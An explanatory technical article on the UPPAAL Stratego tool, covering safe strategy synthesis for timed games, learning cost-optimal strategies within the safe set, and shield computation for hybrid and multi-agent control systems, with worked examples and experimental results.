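# UPPAAL Stratego: computing safe strategies for timed games and optimizing within them by learning

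## What UPPAAL Stratego does and how a problem is modelled for it

UPPAAL Stratego is a software tool for designing controllers, the programs that decide what a machine or a schedule should do next. Kim Guldstrand Larsen's group at Aalborg University in Denmark developed it. *Uppaal Stratego*, by David, Jensen and colleagues, introduced it in 2015 at TACAS, a conference on tools for analysing computer systems. The user describes what the controller and its surroundings can do, and the tool computes which actions respect a hard rule whatever the surroundings do. It then uses reinforcement learning to search among those actions for behaviour that keeps a chosen quantity low, improving by trial and error in simulated runs.

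Many control problems combine a safety requirement with a quantity to optimize. For example, a heating system must never let the pipes freeze, and it should also burn little fuel over a typical winter. The designer wants a proof that the pipes will never freeze, because that rule allows no exceptions, but a good estimate is enough for fuel use because only the average matters.

### Checking a controller and computing one

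Model checking is the older way to get a proof. An engineer writes a controller, and a program explores every state that the controller and its surroundings can reach together, either confirming the rule or finding a run that breaks it. In synthesis, the engineer instead supplies the rule and a model of the available moves, and an algorithm constructs a controller that obeys the rule or reports that none exists. Amir Pnueli and others showed in the 1990s that an algorithm can always determine whether such a controller exists for the kind of timed model described below.

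A synthesized controller does what its designer specified, but it may also behave in ways the designer didn't specify. *Verification and Performance Evaluation of Timed Game Strategies* (David, Fang and colleagues, 2014) gives a toy example in which two professors, Kim and Jan, share a newspaper of four sections and must both finish within 80 time units. The tool found a strategy that guarantees this. Under that strategy, Kim also always finishes before Jan and waits about 5.4 time units on average, compared with Jan's 11.6, though the specification required neither. Earlier synthesis tools only produced the strategy, so users had to model it by hand to find such properties. David and colleagues removed that step, but they could only analyse a strategy, and left improving one with machine learning to future work.

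### Clocks, moves and costs

The models are timed automata, which are finite-state machines with real-valued clocks. Each machine has locations (such as "waiting" and "reading") connected by edges. All clocks advance together. An edge can have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold for the machine to take that edge, and it can reset clocks to zero. A location can have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the machine stays there. Modellers use invariants to force something to happen by a certain time.

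A state is a location ℓ together with the current clock values v. The machine can either wait for a time d, which moves it from (ℓ, v) to (ℓ, v + d), or take an edge, which is instantaneous. To add costs, the modeller gives each location a price rate P(ℓ). Waiting there for d time units costs P(ℓ) · d, edges are free, and the cost of a run is the total cost of its waits.

The modeller turns the automaton into a timed game by dividing its edges between two players, the controller and the environment. In the diagrams, the controller's edges are solid and the environment's are dashed. Both players can wait, and the wait ends when either one moves. Stratego users normally draw a stochastic priced timed game, in which the environment's moves and delays also follow known probability distributions and runs accumulate a cost.

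A strategy specifies which actions the controller may take in each state, including waiting. Strategies in Stratego are memoryless, meaning they depend only on the current state. A deterministic strategy allows one action in each state, while a non-deterministic strategy may allow several. A stochastic strategy assigns probabilities to the actions.

The most important non-deterministic strategy is the most permissive safe strategy, which allows every action compatible with the guarantee. If two strategies both keep a rule of the form "this never happens", a controller that may take any action either of them allows in each state will also keep the rule, so merging all such strategies gives the most permissive one. This argument fails if the guarantee is only to reach a goal eventually, because a controller could switch forever between two good plans and complete neither. It works again with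 a deadline, because "reach the goal by time T" means "never let T pass with the goal unreached". *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) shows that if any strategy meets the deadline, a unique most permissive one exists, provided that the model has a clock that never resets and that no run can take infinitely many steps in a finite time.

### One model, two readings

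Stratego's central design choice is to interpret the same model in two ways. To guarantee the hard rule, the tool ignores the probabilities and costs and treats the environment as an opponent that will make the worst possible move at the worst time. To optimize performance, it restores both and treats the environment's moves as random.

In one of UPPAAL's worked examples, Kim has to get from Aalborg to Sydney within 60 minutes. A bicycle takes 42 to 45 minutes. A car takes 20 minutes with probability 10/11, but with probability 1/11 it meets heavy traffic and may take 140. A train arrives within 6 minutes and then takes up to 35, but with probability 1/11 it does not run, and Kim must wait for another or go home and choose again.

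The car can't guarantee that Kim arrives within the hour, because an opponent who controls the traffic can make it heavy. The safe strategy allows the bicycle, and also the train while there is still time to go back for the bicycle. It guarantees arrival within the hour, with a mean trip of about 33 minutes. If the tool minimizes the average and ignores the deadline, Kim takes the car, and the mean drops to 15.4 minutes, but the chance of arriving on time is only about 0.94. Minimizing the average within the safe strategy gives mostly the train, with the bicycle in reserve, and a mean of 22.4 minutes, about seven minutes longer than without the deadline.

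This works only if the two readings describe the same possible events, and they do. A cost variable only records what happens. No guard or invariant may depend on it, so removing it neither blocks nor creates any run. The probability distributions give weight only to moves that the game already permits, so the opponent could have chosen any run that chance can produce. A strategy that is safe against all of the opponent's choices is therefore also safe against random ones. David and colleagues write in the tool paper that the abstraction "merely forgets the likelihood and cost of various behaviors".

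The two kinds of result therefore rest on different assumptions. If trains failed one time in three instead of one in eleven, the 60-minute guarantee would still hold, but the figure of 22.4 minutes would be wrong. If a train could take 70 minutes, the guarantee would fail too, since the limits on durations belong to both readings. The modeller also has to make sure that the safety analysis includes everything relevant to the rule. It leaves out any continuously changing quantity that the tool handles as a meter, so if the rule concerns such a quantity, the model needs a second version of it built from clocks or whole numbers.

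### What the tool combines

Most of UPPAAL Stratego's components existed before 2015. UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata developed jointly by Uppsala and Aalborg universities, dates from 1995. UPPAAL Tiga added synthesis for timed games in 2005. It works symbolically, processing whole sets of states at once, so its results hold for every run of the model. In 2011, UPPAAL SMC added statistical model checking, which uses many simulated runs to estimate a probability or an average with a given confidence. The learning method came from the 2014 paper on minimal expected cost.

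The 2015 paper combined these in one tool and let users name strategies. A user can compute a strategy, store it, check further properties under it, optimize within it, store the result under another name and compare the two. Without this, it would be hard to use the output of the synthesis step as the input of the learning step, which the combination depends on. Stratego has since become part of the main program, UPPAAL 5.

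Larsen argues for building controllers from models because manufacturers are under pressure to deliver more functions on tight schedules and budgets without making their products less dependable. Engineers who write a control program by hand have to check and correct it repeatedly, whereas a synthesized program is correct by construction with respect to the model, and they can adapt it by changing the objective and computing again. In lecture slides, Larsen (2022) says a controller should be safe, optimal, and compact enough to fit the embedded hardware it runs on.

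### Sharing a newspaper

The example in the 2015 paper is a larger version of the professors' problem. Kim, Marius, Peter and Jakob, four of the paper's authors, share one newspaper with four sections: comics, sport, local news and economy. Each wants to read the sections in his own order, and only one person can hold a section at a time. Reading times vary, so the readers need a strategy that responds to who has finished which section, rather than a fixed timetable.

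The model of one reader has two rows of locations. In the top row he is waiting for his next section, and in the bottom row he is reading it. A solid edge leads down from each waiting location because the controller decides when he picks up a section. A dashed edge leads out of each reading location because the environment decides when he finishes. Four true-or-false variables, shared by all the readers, record which sections are taken, and a reader can pick up a section only while it is free. The reader whose model the paper shows spends between 10 and 11 minutes on sport. The environment may choose any duration in that interval when the model is treated as a game, and all durations in it are equally likely when the model is treated as stochastic. A stopwatch, `WTime`, adds up the time he has spent waiting, which is the cost. It runs at rate 1 in the waiting locations and rate 0 in the others.

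Kim has a plane to catch in an hour. David, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *UPPAAL STRATEGO*, a poster on the same example, write the request as

`strategy Travel = control: A<> Kim.Done && time <= 60`

The keyword `control:` starts strategy synthesis. `A` means "on every run" and `<>` means "at some moment", so with this line the user asks for a strategy under which Kim always finishes within 60 minutes, to be stored as `Travel`. If a rule must hold at every moment, the user writes `A[]` instead of `A<>`.

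Can Marius come along? The authors check this with a second query, under `Travel`, and the answer is no. On the poster they put a question of this sort about Peter:

`E<> Peter.Done && time <= 60 under Travel`

`E` means "on some run", and `under Travel` restricts the controller to what `Travel` allows. If the answer to such a query is no, then no run in which the controller maintains its guarantee to Kim is fast enough, however quickly everyone reads.

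The third query turns to performance. Peter would like to finish early, if Kim's plane allows it:

`strategy PeterTravel = minE [<=60]: <> Peter.Done under Travel`

`minE` starts the learning method, which looks for low expected cost. In the general form, `minE(cost)`, the user names the cost to minimize; here it is Peter's time. The bound `[<=60]` limits the length of the simulated runs the tool learns from. The clause `under Travel` restricts learning to actions that `Travel` allows, so Kim still makes the plane.

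Learning can improve a strategy only if the strategy leaves several options open, and the documentation is a little confusing about when it does. The current manual page, UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, describes the strategy from a reach-the-goal query as deterministic and only the one from an `A[]` query as permissive. If that held for `Travel`, the third query would have nothing to improve. Yet in the Sydney example the safe strategy also comes from an `A<>` query with a deadline, and learning within it cuts the mean trip from 33 minutes to 22.4, so that strategy evidently leaves several options open. A cautious user can avoid the question by writing the deadline as an `A[]` query, which requires that at every moment either Kim is done or the hour has not yet passed.

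The last query concerns Jakob, for whom nothing was optimized. It has the form `Pr[<=60](<> Jakob.Done) under PeterTravel` and uses simulation to estimate the probability that he finishes within a given time, which the paper reports as 0.9 or more. Unlike the answer about Marius, this estimate depends on the assumed distribution of reading times and may vary slightly between runs.

A non-deterministic strategy can allow several actions at once, so estimating its performance requires an assumption about which one the controller will take. Stratego assumes the controller chooses uniformly at random among the allowed actions. The 33-minute mean for the safe trip to Sydney is therefore the mean for a traveller who picks randomly among safe options, and the improvement to 22.4 minutes is measured against that baseline. A traveller who chose sensibly using a timetable might have averaged less than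 33 minutes without any learning.

In the 2015 version, the user could not have checked the question about Marius under `PeterTravel`. Symbolic checking requires a strategy expressed entirely in zones (sets of clock values described by bounds on the clocks and on their differences), and learned strategies are not expressed that way. The guarantee that Kim meets the deadline under `PeterTravel` therefore comes from `Travel`. `PeterTravel` selects only actions that `Travel` allows, and the tool has already proved those safe.

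## Computing every safe action

The algorithm that proves a strategy such as `Travel` obeys the rule starts with every state the rule permits, then removes those from which the controller can't guarantee that the rule will keep holding. It is easiest to understand in a game without clocks, which has only finitely many states.

### Shrinking the safe set

The algorithm starts with all states that currently satisfy the rule. It removes those from which the environment can break the rule on the next move whatever the controller does. This may leave other states with no safe moves, because their only safe moves led to the states just removed, so the algorithm repeats the check until a pass removes nothing.

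Cassez, Larsen and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers*, a textbook chapter, write this with an operator called CPre, for "controllable predecessors". A state belongs to CPre(T) if the controller has an action there after which the play is certain to be in T, even if the environment makes a move of its own instead. The computation is then

W₀ = S, Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ ∩ CPre(Wᵢ₋₁)

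The set Wᵢ contains the states from which the controller can keep the rule for at least i rounds. The sets only shrink, so in a finite game they must stop changing. The final set W satisfies

W = S ∩ CPre(W)

and is the largest set that does. (The empty set also satisfies the equation, which is why the definition asks for the largest.) If the initial state is in W, the controller can keep the rule forever, and otherwise no controller can. The most permissive strategy follows directly: in each state of W, allow every action after which the play is certain to remain in W.

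The chapter's example has four locations, L0 to L3. From L0, the environment can send the play to L1 or L2 whatever the controller picks. In L1, action b leads to L3 and action a avoids it. In L2, action a leads to L3 and action b leads back to L0. If the rule is to avoid L3, the first pass removes nothing, and the strategy allows both actions in L0, only a in L1 and only b in L2. If the rule also forbids L1, S contains only L0 and L2. The first pass then removes L0, because the environment can move to L1. The next pass removes L2, because the only action there that avoids L3 leads to L0. Nothing is left, so no controller can keep this rule.

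### Clocks and zones

A clock can take any real value, so a timed game has infinitely many states and the algorithm can't check them one by one. *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems* (Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis, 1995) presented algorithms for this case. UPPAAL Tiga, the component Stratego uses for synthesis, runs a faster method from *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games* (Cassez, David and colleagues). This method works on zones, which are sets of clock values defined by bounds such as x ≤ 5 or x − y > 2.

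With clocks, the predecessor operator also has to account for waiting. When the algorithm works back from a target set, it adds a state if the controller can wait there and then be in the target or take an edge into it, provided that the environment has no edge to a state outside the target during the wait. Suppose the controller can move to the goal once x ≥ 2, and the environment can leave for another location while x < 1. If x is already 2 or more, the controller can move at once. If x is at least 1 but less than 2, the controller can safely wait because the environment's edge has closed. If x is below 1, the environment could leave during the wait. The first backward step therefore adds the zone x ≥ 1.

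If the target is a finite union of zones, so is the result of each step. The zones' bounds are whole numbers, and the algorithm needn't distinguish between clock values above the largest constant in the model, so only finitely many zones can occur and the computation ends. For a rule of the form "this never happens", Tiga can swap the players, computing the states from which the environment can force a violation and keeping the rest.

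A purely backward computation also processes states that no play reaches. The algorithm by Cassez and colleagues instead explores forward from the initial state, sends information about winning states back along the edges, and stops once it finds that the initial state is winning. Stopping early saves time for a user who needs only one strategy, but Stratego's learning step needs all the safe options.

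### Why a largest safe strategy exists

One strategy is more permissive than another if, in every state, it allows every action the other allows. For a "never" rule, merging all the safe strategies gives a strategy that is also safe. No safe strategy includes an action that may lead out of the set W, because that action can put the environment in a winning position, and actions that stay inside W are safe in any combination.

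Staying inside the winning set is not enough when the controller has to reach a goal. For example, suppose rooms A and B each have a door to the exit and a door to the other room. One plan is to go from A to B and leave from there, and another is to go from B to A and leave from there. Each plan works, but a controller that may follow either could walk back and forth forever. No winning strategy contains both plans, so there is no most permissive one. The algorithm for such goals has to record how many rounds each state is from the goal and choose actions that bring the play closer.

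A deadline removes the difficulty if the game has a clock that never resets and no run can take infinitely many steps in finite time (the "non-Zeno" condition). David and colleagues state in Theorem 1 of their 2014 paper that, under these conditions, if any strategy guarantees reaching the goal within time T, then so do a memoryless deterministic strategy and a unique, memoryless most permissive strategy.

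The clock is necessary because the current state must show how much time is left. The non-Zeno condition rules out a controller that walks between the two rooms in half a minute, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Such a controller would keep moving forever without reaching the deadline or leaving.

The theorem doesn't extend from time to cost. No algorithm can decide, for every priced timed game, whether a controller can guarantee reaching the goal with a total cost of at most B, although the question is decidable for games with a single clock. Elapsed time is another clock, which zones can describe, but cost grows at a different rate in each location. A Stratego user can therefore demand a guarantee that a job finishes by six o'clock, but can only ask for an energy bill that is low on average.

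### A deadline of 210

David and colleagues use a small process to show the value of the most permissive strategy. Its first step costs nothing and ends at a random time t between 0 and 100. The controller then has three options. Action a starts a task that lasts 60 to 120 time units and costs 3 per unit. Action b starts one that lasts 20 to 140 units and costs 2 per unit. The controller can also wait, which costs 4 per unit. In that case the environment ends the process at a random moment 90 to 100 units later, and the controller can end it with action w after exactly 100 units. All durations are uniformly distributed, and the whole process must end by time 210.

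| Choice | Longest remaining time | Expected remaining cost | Meets the deadline if |
|---|---|---|---|
| b at once | 140 | 2 × 80 = 160 | t ≤ 70 |
| a at once | 120 | 3 × 90 = 270 | t ≤ 90 |
| wait, then w | 100 | 4 × 95 = 380 | always |

The last column comes from adding the longest remaining time to t and comparing the sum with 210. Waiting for w is legal in every case, a is legal if t is at most 90, and b is legal if t is at most 70. The controller may also delay starting b until the overall clock shows 70, and a until it shows 90. These conditions are zones. For each location, Tiga stores a strategy as a list of zones, each paired with an action that the controller may take in that zone.

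Without a deadline, the controller should always choose b at once, for an expected cost of 160. With the deadline, Tiga's early-stopping search returns the single strategy "always wait for w", which is safe and costs 380. The best safe strategy takes the cheapest legal option for each t. Since t is at most 70 with probability 0.7, between 70 and 90 with probability 0.2 and above 90 with probability 0.1, its expected cost is

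0.7 × 160 + 0.2 × 270 + 0.1 × 380 = 204

A learning algorithm restricted to "always wait for w" could never get the cost below 380, whereas the whole safe set contains the strategy with a cost of 204. But when David and colleagues simulated a controller that chose safe actions at random, the average cost was about 404, worse than always waiting, because it sometimes incurs the cost of a long wait and then starts a task anyway.

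### When exact computation is out of reach

Many controllers manage temperatures, voltages or speeds, which follow differential equations. A hybrid system combines such continuous change with discrete jumps, and zones can't generally describe its states. Whether a hybrid system can get from one state to another is undecidable in general, so safety can't be computed exactly.

A common way around this is to divide the state space into a grid and treat each cell as one state of a finite game. Cell C has a transition to cell C′ under an action if at least one state in C can end up in C′ by the controller's next decision. The algorithm then computes W as before. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) prove that a strategy that is safe on the cells is also safe in the original model. They call this strategy a shield, because it restricts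 which actions a learning system may take. The converse doesn't hold, because an action is legal in a cell only if it is safe from every state in that cell. A coarse grid may therefore have no safe strategy even when the system does.

The theorem assumes that the transitions between cells are correct, and computing them is the hard part. One option is to over-approximate, which means computing a set that contains every state the system can reach. This may add transitions that never happen, which makes the shield too cautious but keeps it safe. The other option is to simulate the system from evenly spaced points in each cell and record where the runs end. This can miss transitions, so an unsafe action may look safe. It is called the "barbaric method", a term credited to Oded Maler, who co-wrote the 1995 paper.

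Brorholt and colleagues compared the two methods on a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds a player decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce removes a random 3 to 15% of the ball's speed, and the player must keep it from coming to rest. For over-approximation they used JuliaReach, a program for computing reachable states. They tested the sampled shields with a player that chose at random among the allowed actions, because a trained player might have learned to avoid danger and so never test the shield.

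| Method | Cell size | Setting | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run in a million |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | no unsafe run in a million |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | starting state judged unsafe |
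| JuliaReach | 0.01 | time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

On the same grid, sampling took 19 minutes and over-approximation took 41 hours, and the two shields largely agreed. However, sampling with too few points produced an unsafe shield that let the ball come to rest. When the time step was too coarse, over-approximation with JuliaReach ran for a day and wrongly classified a safe starting state as unsafe, an error that wastes time but doesn't compromise safety.

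A million clean runs are strong evidence, though they still leave room for a failure rate of about five in a million at 99% confidence. (The paper prints a lower bound of 99.9999% for the ball's safety and 99.9995% for the other models, and a million runs support only 99.9995%.)

The results for a voltage converter are more worrying. On the coarsest grid, sampling two points per dimension gave a shield that passed every test. With three or four points on the same grid, the algorithm found additional transitions and classified the starting state as unsafe. The two-point shield existed only because the samples had missed these transitions, and testing did not reveal the error. Although the computation was wrong, the shield may have been safe in practice, since finer grids do yield one.

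### UPPAAL Coshy

In 2023 the sampling method was a separate program, and the researchers adapted it to each model by hand. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, built it into UPPAAL. The user writes `acontrol:` in place of `control:` and describes the grid:

`acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop { v[-13,13]:1300, p[0,11]:550, Ball.location }`

This query specifies a shield under which the ball never enters the location `Stop`. The grid divides velocity into 1,300 intervals and height into 550, with one layer for each of the ball's two locations, giving 1,430,000 cells. The computation took 218 seconds. For each sampled state and action, the tool simulates the model until the controller's next choice, so the time between choices may vary. The model can also call external C code, because the tool only has to run the model.

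The result is not a proof, because Coshy can miss both transitions between sample points and rare random outcomes. The 2023 work covered random outcomes systematically, for instance by assuming the worst loss of speed at each bounce. Coshy can't identify such worst cases automatically, so it draws random outcomes from the simulator and repeats each simulation as many times as the user specifies. The user can also leave variables out of the grid to save time, and the tool then fixes them at their initial values. This is harmless for a cost meter, but it can make the shield unsound if the variable affects safety.

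The edge of the grid raises a similar problem, since a fast ball can leave the range given for velocity. By default, the tool then stops with an error. The user can instead declare everything outside the grid safe, declare it unsafe, or let the tool decide by sampling states there. For the ball, the tool sampled states that may never occur, such as a ball at rest in `Stop` with a velocity of 26, and classified leaving the grid as unsafe. The resulting shield forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast. Declaring the outside safe gives a more permissive shield, but the user has to know that the outside is in fact safe.

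Brorholt and colleagues recommend testing each shield afterwards with statistical model checking. They simulated 10,000 runs for each of their models and found none unsafe, which puts the failure probability below about 0.05% with 99% confidence.

### Changing the coordinates

Much of the computation is needed because a rectangular grid fits the system's motion poorly. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a point that circles a round obstacle at the origin. Every orbit outside the obstacle is safe. On a coarse grid in x and y, however, each cell next to the obstacle contains some state that moves into an unsafe cell. The algorithm removes those cells, then the cells that can lead to them, and so on until none are left. In polar coordinates (angle and distance from the origin), the distance never changes,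 so no safe cell leads to an unsafe one and the same algorithm removes nothing further.

For the ball, the useful quantity is mechanical energy per unit of mass, 9.81p + v²/2, where p is height and v is velocity. It stays constant while the ball is in the air. Replacing height with energy cut the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. In Coshy, where the grid has a layer for each of the ball's two locations, the same change reduces the grid from 1,430,000 cells to 1,300, and the query takes 5 seconds.

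The change of coordinates has to preserve the information the controller needs. Energy and height don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling, and with those coordinates every cell came out unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed in suitable new coordinates is safe in the old ones, provided the transitions are correct. If the transitions come from sampling, their correctness is as uncertain as before.

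Finding good coordinates usually takes some knowledge of the physics. For a pole balanced on a cart, no helpful constant quantity was known. The coordinates instead came from running only three passes of the safety computation on a coarse grid, fitting a curve to the boundaries that emerged, and measuring the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. This gave a modest reduction in grid size, from 900 cells to 400.

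### Many controllers at once

New coordinates don't help much when a system has many controllers, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compute a separate shield for each controller, or agent, using only the variables the agent can observe.

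Their main example is a line of ten cars, in which every car except the leader must keep a distance of more than 0 and less than 200 metres from the car ahead. No shield exists for a middle car considered on its own, because the car behind might run into it, a collision brings both cars to a standstill, and a stationary car can't avoid one ahead that reverses. They therefore compute each car's shield under the assumption that the car behind won't hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The rearmost car's shield needs no such assumption, the next car's shield relies on the rearmost car's, and so on up the line. They prove that if each agent relies only on agents earlier in the order, the shields together keep the whole system safe, as long as they allow at least one joint action in every state. The cars don't have to communicate while driving.

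With three cars, the computation of a single shield for the whole system was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With the maximum distance reduced to 50 metres, it took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for separate shields. For the full range, computing one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use a copy of it. The method also worked on a network of ten chemical production units, where a unit can avoid running dry only if its suppliers are guaranteed not to run dry either.

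The faster method requires the user to find the guarantees by hand, which the paper calls "an art". It also covers only discrete state spaces, so the user must first divide a continuous state space into a grid. Separate shields may also forbid actions that would be safe if the agents coordinated.

The fixed order is a restriction too, since two agents can't each rely on the other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) removes it by checking all the agents' promises together in one fixed-point computation. In the paper's smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. Both must always choose 0 if neither can assume anything about the other, but if one promises to choose 0, the other is free to choose 1. The method searches a finite library of such promises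 and keeps the combinations that pass the check, so it can find the best safe behaviour only if the library contains promises that permit it. Checking the environment and all the promises at once also probably loses some of the reduction in computation that Brorholt and colleagues got by treating each agent separately.

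## Learning the cheapest strategy among the safe ones

The most permissive safe strategy leaves open which allowed action the controller should take. Stratego chooses by simulation. It tries safe actions at random, records which ones led to low costs, and makes those more likely in the next round.

### The learning loop

The method that David and colleagues published in 2014 repeats five steps:

1. Simulate a batch of runs in which the controller picks its actions at random, using the current strategy's probabilities. In the first round, all safe actions are equally likely.
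2. Keep the cheapest runs and discard the rest.
3. Fit a new strategy to the kept runs, so that the actions in them become more likely in similar states.
4. Make a deterministic copy of the new strategy, which always takes the most probable action.
5. Estimate the copy's expected cost from a fresh batch of runs, and store it if it is the best so far.

The next round simulates the probabilistic version of the strategy, so the controller keeps trying alternatives. If several rounds in a row bring no improvement, the tool goes back to choosing uniformly at random but keeps the best strategy it has found. These restarts help it escape mediocre strategies that small changes can't improve. After a set number of rounds or restarts, it outputs the best deterministic strategy.

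Jensen and Taankvist trace the learning loop on the deadline example in *Learning Optimal Scheduling for Time Uncertain Settings*, the thesis behind the 2014 paper. The best safe strategy in this example is to choose b until time 70, choose a from 70 to 90, and wait after that. By the second round, the controller had stopped waiting when a cheaper action was allowed. By the tenth, it chose b before time 60, a between 70 and 90, and waited after 90. It still mixed a and b between 60 and 70, but the deterministic version of the controller switched from b to a at exactly 70, the optimal time.

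### Three ways to represent a strategy

The learner has to generalize from the clock values in the kept runs to values it has never seen. The 2014 paper tries three methods, each of which stores a separate rule for every location.

The covariance method collects the clock values at which the kept runs took a given action. It computes their mean m and their covariance matrix Q, which describes how widely the values spread and how the clocks vary together. The distance d(v) from new clock values v to this cloud of points is given by

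d(v)² = (v − m)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (v − m)

and the action gets the weight N · e^(−d(v)), where N is the number of points. The weights of all the actions, divided by their sum, are the probabilities. An action is therefore more likely near the clock values where it worked before.

Logistic regression fits a curve instead. If the controller can either take action a or wait, and there is one clock x, the probability of a is

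f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁x)))

In the paper's example, β₀ is −1.131 and β₁ is 0.647, so waiting and acting are equally likely at x ≈ 1.75. The controller mostly waits before that point and mostly acts after it. With more than two options, the tool fits one curve for each option against all the others.

The splitting method uses a decision tree that starts as a single leaf giving every action the same weight. In each round, it selects the leaves where the most kept runs took an action other than the one the leaf weights most heavily, and splits each leaf in two. To choose where to split, it tries a cut on each clock, halfway between the smallest and largest values in the kept runs, and counts the actions on either side.

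Suppose ten kept runs reach a leaf, with x ranging from 0 to 4. Below x = 2, four runs take a and one takes b, while above it all five take b. The counts (4, 1) and (0, 5) are √32 ≈ 5.7 apart. If cutting clock y in the middle gives (2, 3) on both sides, the distance is 0, so the tool splits on x:

```
            x ≤ 2 ?
           /       \
        yes         no
    mostly a      mostly b
```

Each new leaf then gets its own weights. In one tree from David and colleagues, a leaf has weights of 3, 1 and 3 for its three actions, so the actions have probabilities 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7.

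Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary between two actions, whereas a tree can approximate an irregular one with more splits. A tree can grow exponentially and use too much memory, so the tool does not split ranges below a small fixed width.

### Why learning can't break the rule

As with `PeterTravel`, the learner picks only actions that the safe strategy allows. Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*, write this condition as

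σ_opt(γ) ⊆ σ_safe(γ) for every state γ

Every run of the learned strategy σ_opt is also a run of the safe strategy σ_safe, so the safety proof covers it. Too few simulations, wrong probabilities or a badly fitted curve can raise the cost, but they can't produce a run that breaks the safety rule in the model. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner works, so the developers could later replace the learning algorithm without affecting the guarantee.

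The learned strategy can also be unsafe if the safe set contains a mistake. If a shield computed by sampling allows an unsafe action, a learner that minimizes cost may well choose that action because its cost is low.

### The 2014 experiments

David and colleagues used 2,000 runs in each round and another 2,000 to evaluate the result. On the deadline example, the three methods took 31 to 43 seconds and reached costs of 203.7 to 206.3, close to the optimum of 204. One result is slightly below the optimum because the costs are estimated by simulation.

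The other tests were mostly scheduling problems. Several processes each work through a list of tasks in a fixed order. The tasks take a random time, and some need a resource that only one process can use at once. The scheduler decides which process gets the resource and when, and tries to minimize the expected completion time. Kempf, Bozga and Maler had published an exact method for small problems of this kind in 2013, so the learned strategies could be compared with exact solutions.

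| Problem | Random choice | Covariance | Tree | Regression | Learning time | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 18.08 | 17.53 | 17.34 | 17.38 | 27–52 s | 1,063 s |
| Small 2 | 18.56 | 17.75 | 16.90 | 16.83 | 37–70 s | 176 s |
| Small 3 | 19.90 | 19.27 | 19.21 | 19.27 | 46–60 s | 8,548 s |
| Random 1 | 3,947 | 2,213 | 2,303 | 2,218 | 196–331 s | – |
| Random 2 | 8,068 | 4,112 | 4,222 | 3,642 | 282–459 s | – |
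| Random 1, with deadline | 3,966 | 2,765 | 2,780 | 2,766 | 230–351 s | – |
| Random 2, with deadline | 8,059 | 6,343 | 6,307 | 6,358 | 262–324 s | – |

On the small problems, learning always took less than 70 seconds and was 2.5 to 186 times faster than the exact method. David and colleagues report that it found the same strategies, with switching points within 0.5 time units of the optimal ones. That can't be true of every method on every problem, because the covariance result on the second problem is 5% worse than the regression result. Even the best strategies beat random choice by only 3 to 9%, so there was little to gain.

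On the randomly generated problems, which were larger, the best learned strategies cut the expected time by 44% and 55%. With the tightest deadline that Tiga could guarantee, the reductions fell to 30% and 22%, since the learner had fewer actions to choose from. Nobody knows how close these results are to the optimum. On the second random problem without a deadline, the tree's expected time was 16% higher than the regression's, so at least the tree's result was well short of optimal.

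### What the deadline costs

For the trip from Aalborg to Sydney, UPPAAL also gives the mean for choosing at random with no deadline, which separates the effect of the deadline from that of learning. Each mean comes from 500 simulated trips:

| | Choosing at random | Learning to save time |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 28 minutes, on time in about 97% of trips | 15.4 minutes, on time in about 94% |
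| Guaranteed arrival within 60 minutes | 33 minutes | 22.4 minutes |

A strategy learned without the deadline is faster on average than random choice, but it makes the traveller late more often because it always takes the car and risks heavy traffic. Guaranteeing the deadline adds seven minutes, but the learned strategy is still faster than choosing at random with no guarantee.

A tighter deadline can leave almost nothing to learn. In an older version of the model, on UPPAAL's *Examples* page, Kim has only 50 minutes. Packing can take 2 minutes and cycling 45, which leaves 3 minutes to spare, but Kim may have to wait 6 minutes to find out whether the train is running. He therefore has to cycle almost every time, and learning barely improves the safe strategy. With a 60-minute deadline, he has 13 minutes to spare and can try the train first.

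### Restricting the learner or correcting it

Stratego applies the safe strategy during training. The alternative is to train without restrictions and add a shield afterwards that replaces any unsafe action the trained controller chooses. The two approaches are equally safe in operation, but Brorholt and colleagues found in 2023 that Stratego's approach produces better controllers.

In a cruise-control model, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The controller trained under the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for the one the shield corrected only after training. The second controller had learned to rely on actions that the shield then blocked, about 13.5 times per run.

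Part of this gap might have come from the shield picking a replacement action at random whenever several were safe, so Brorholt and colleagues trained that choice as well. Choosing the cheapest replacements lowered the cost to 10,768, though the shield intervened more often. Following the controller's preferences among the safe actions gave 11,493, and minimizing the number of interventions gave 11,791. All three costs are far above 6,912, so choosing better replacements can't make up for having learned the wrong strategy.

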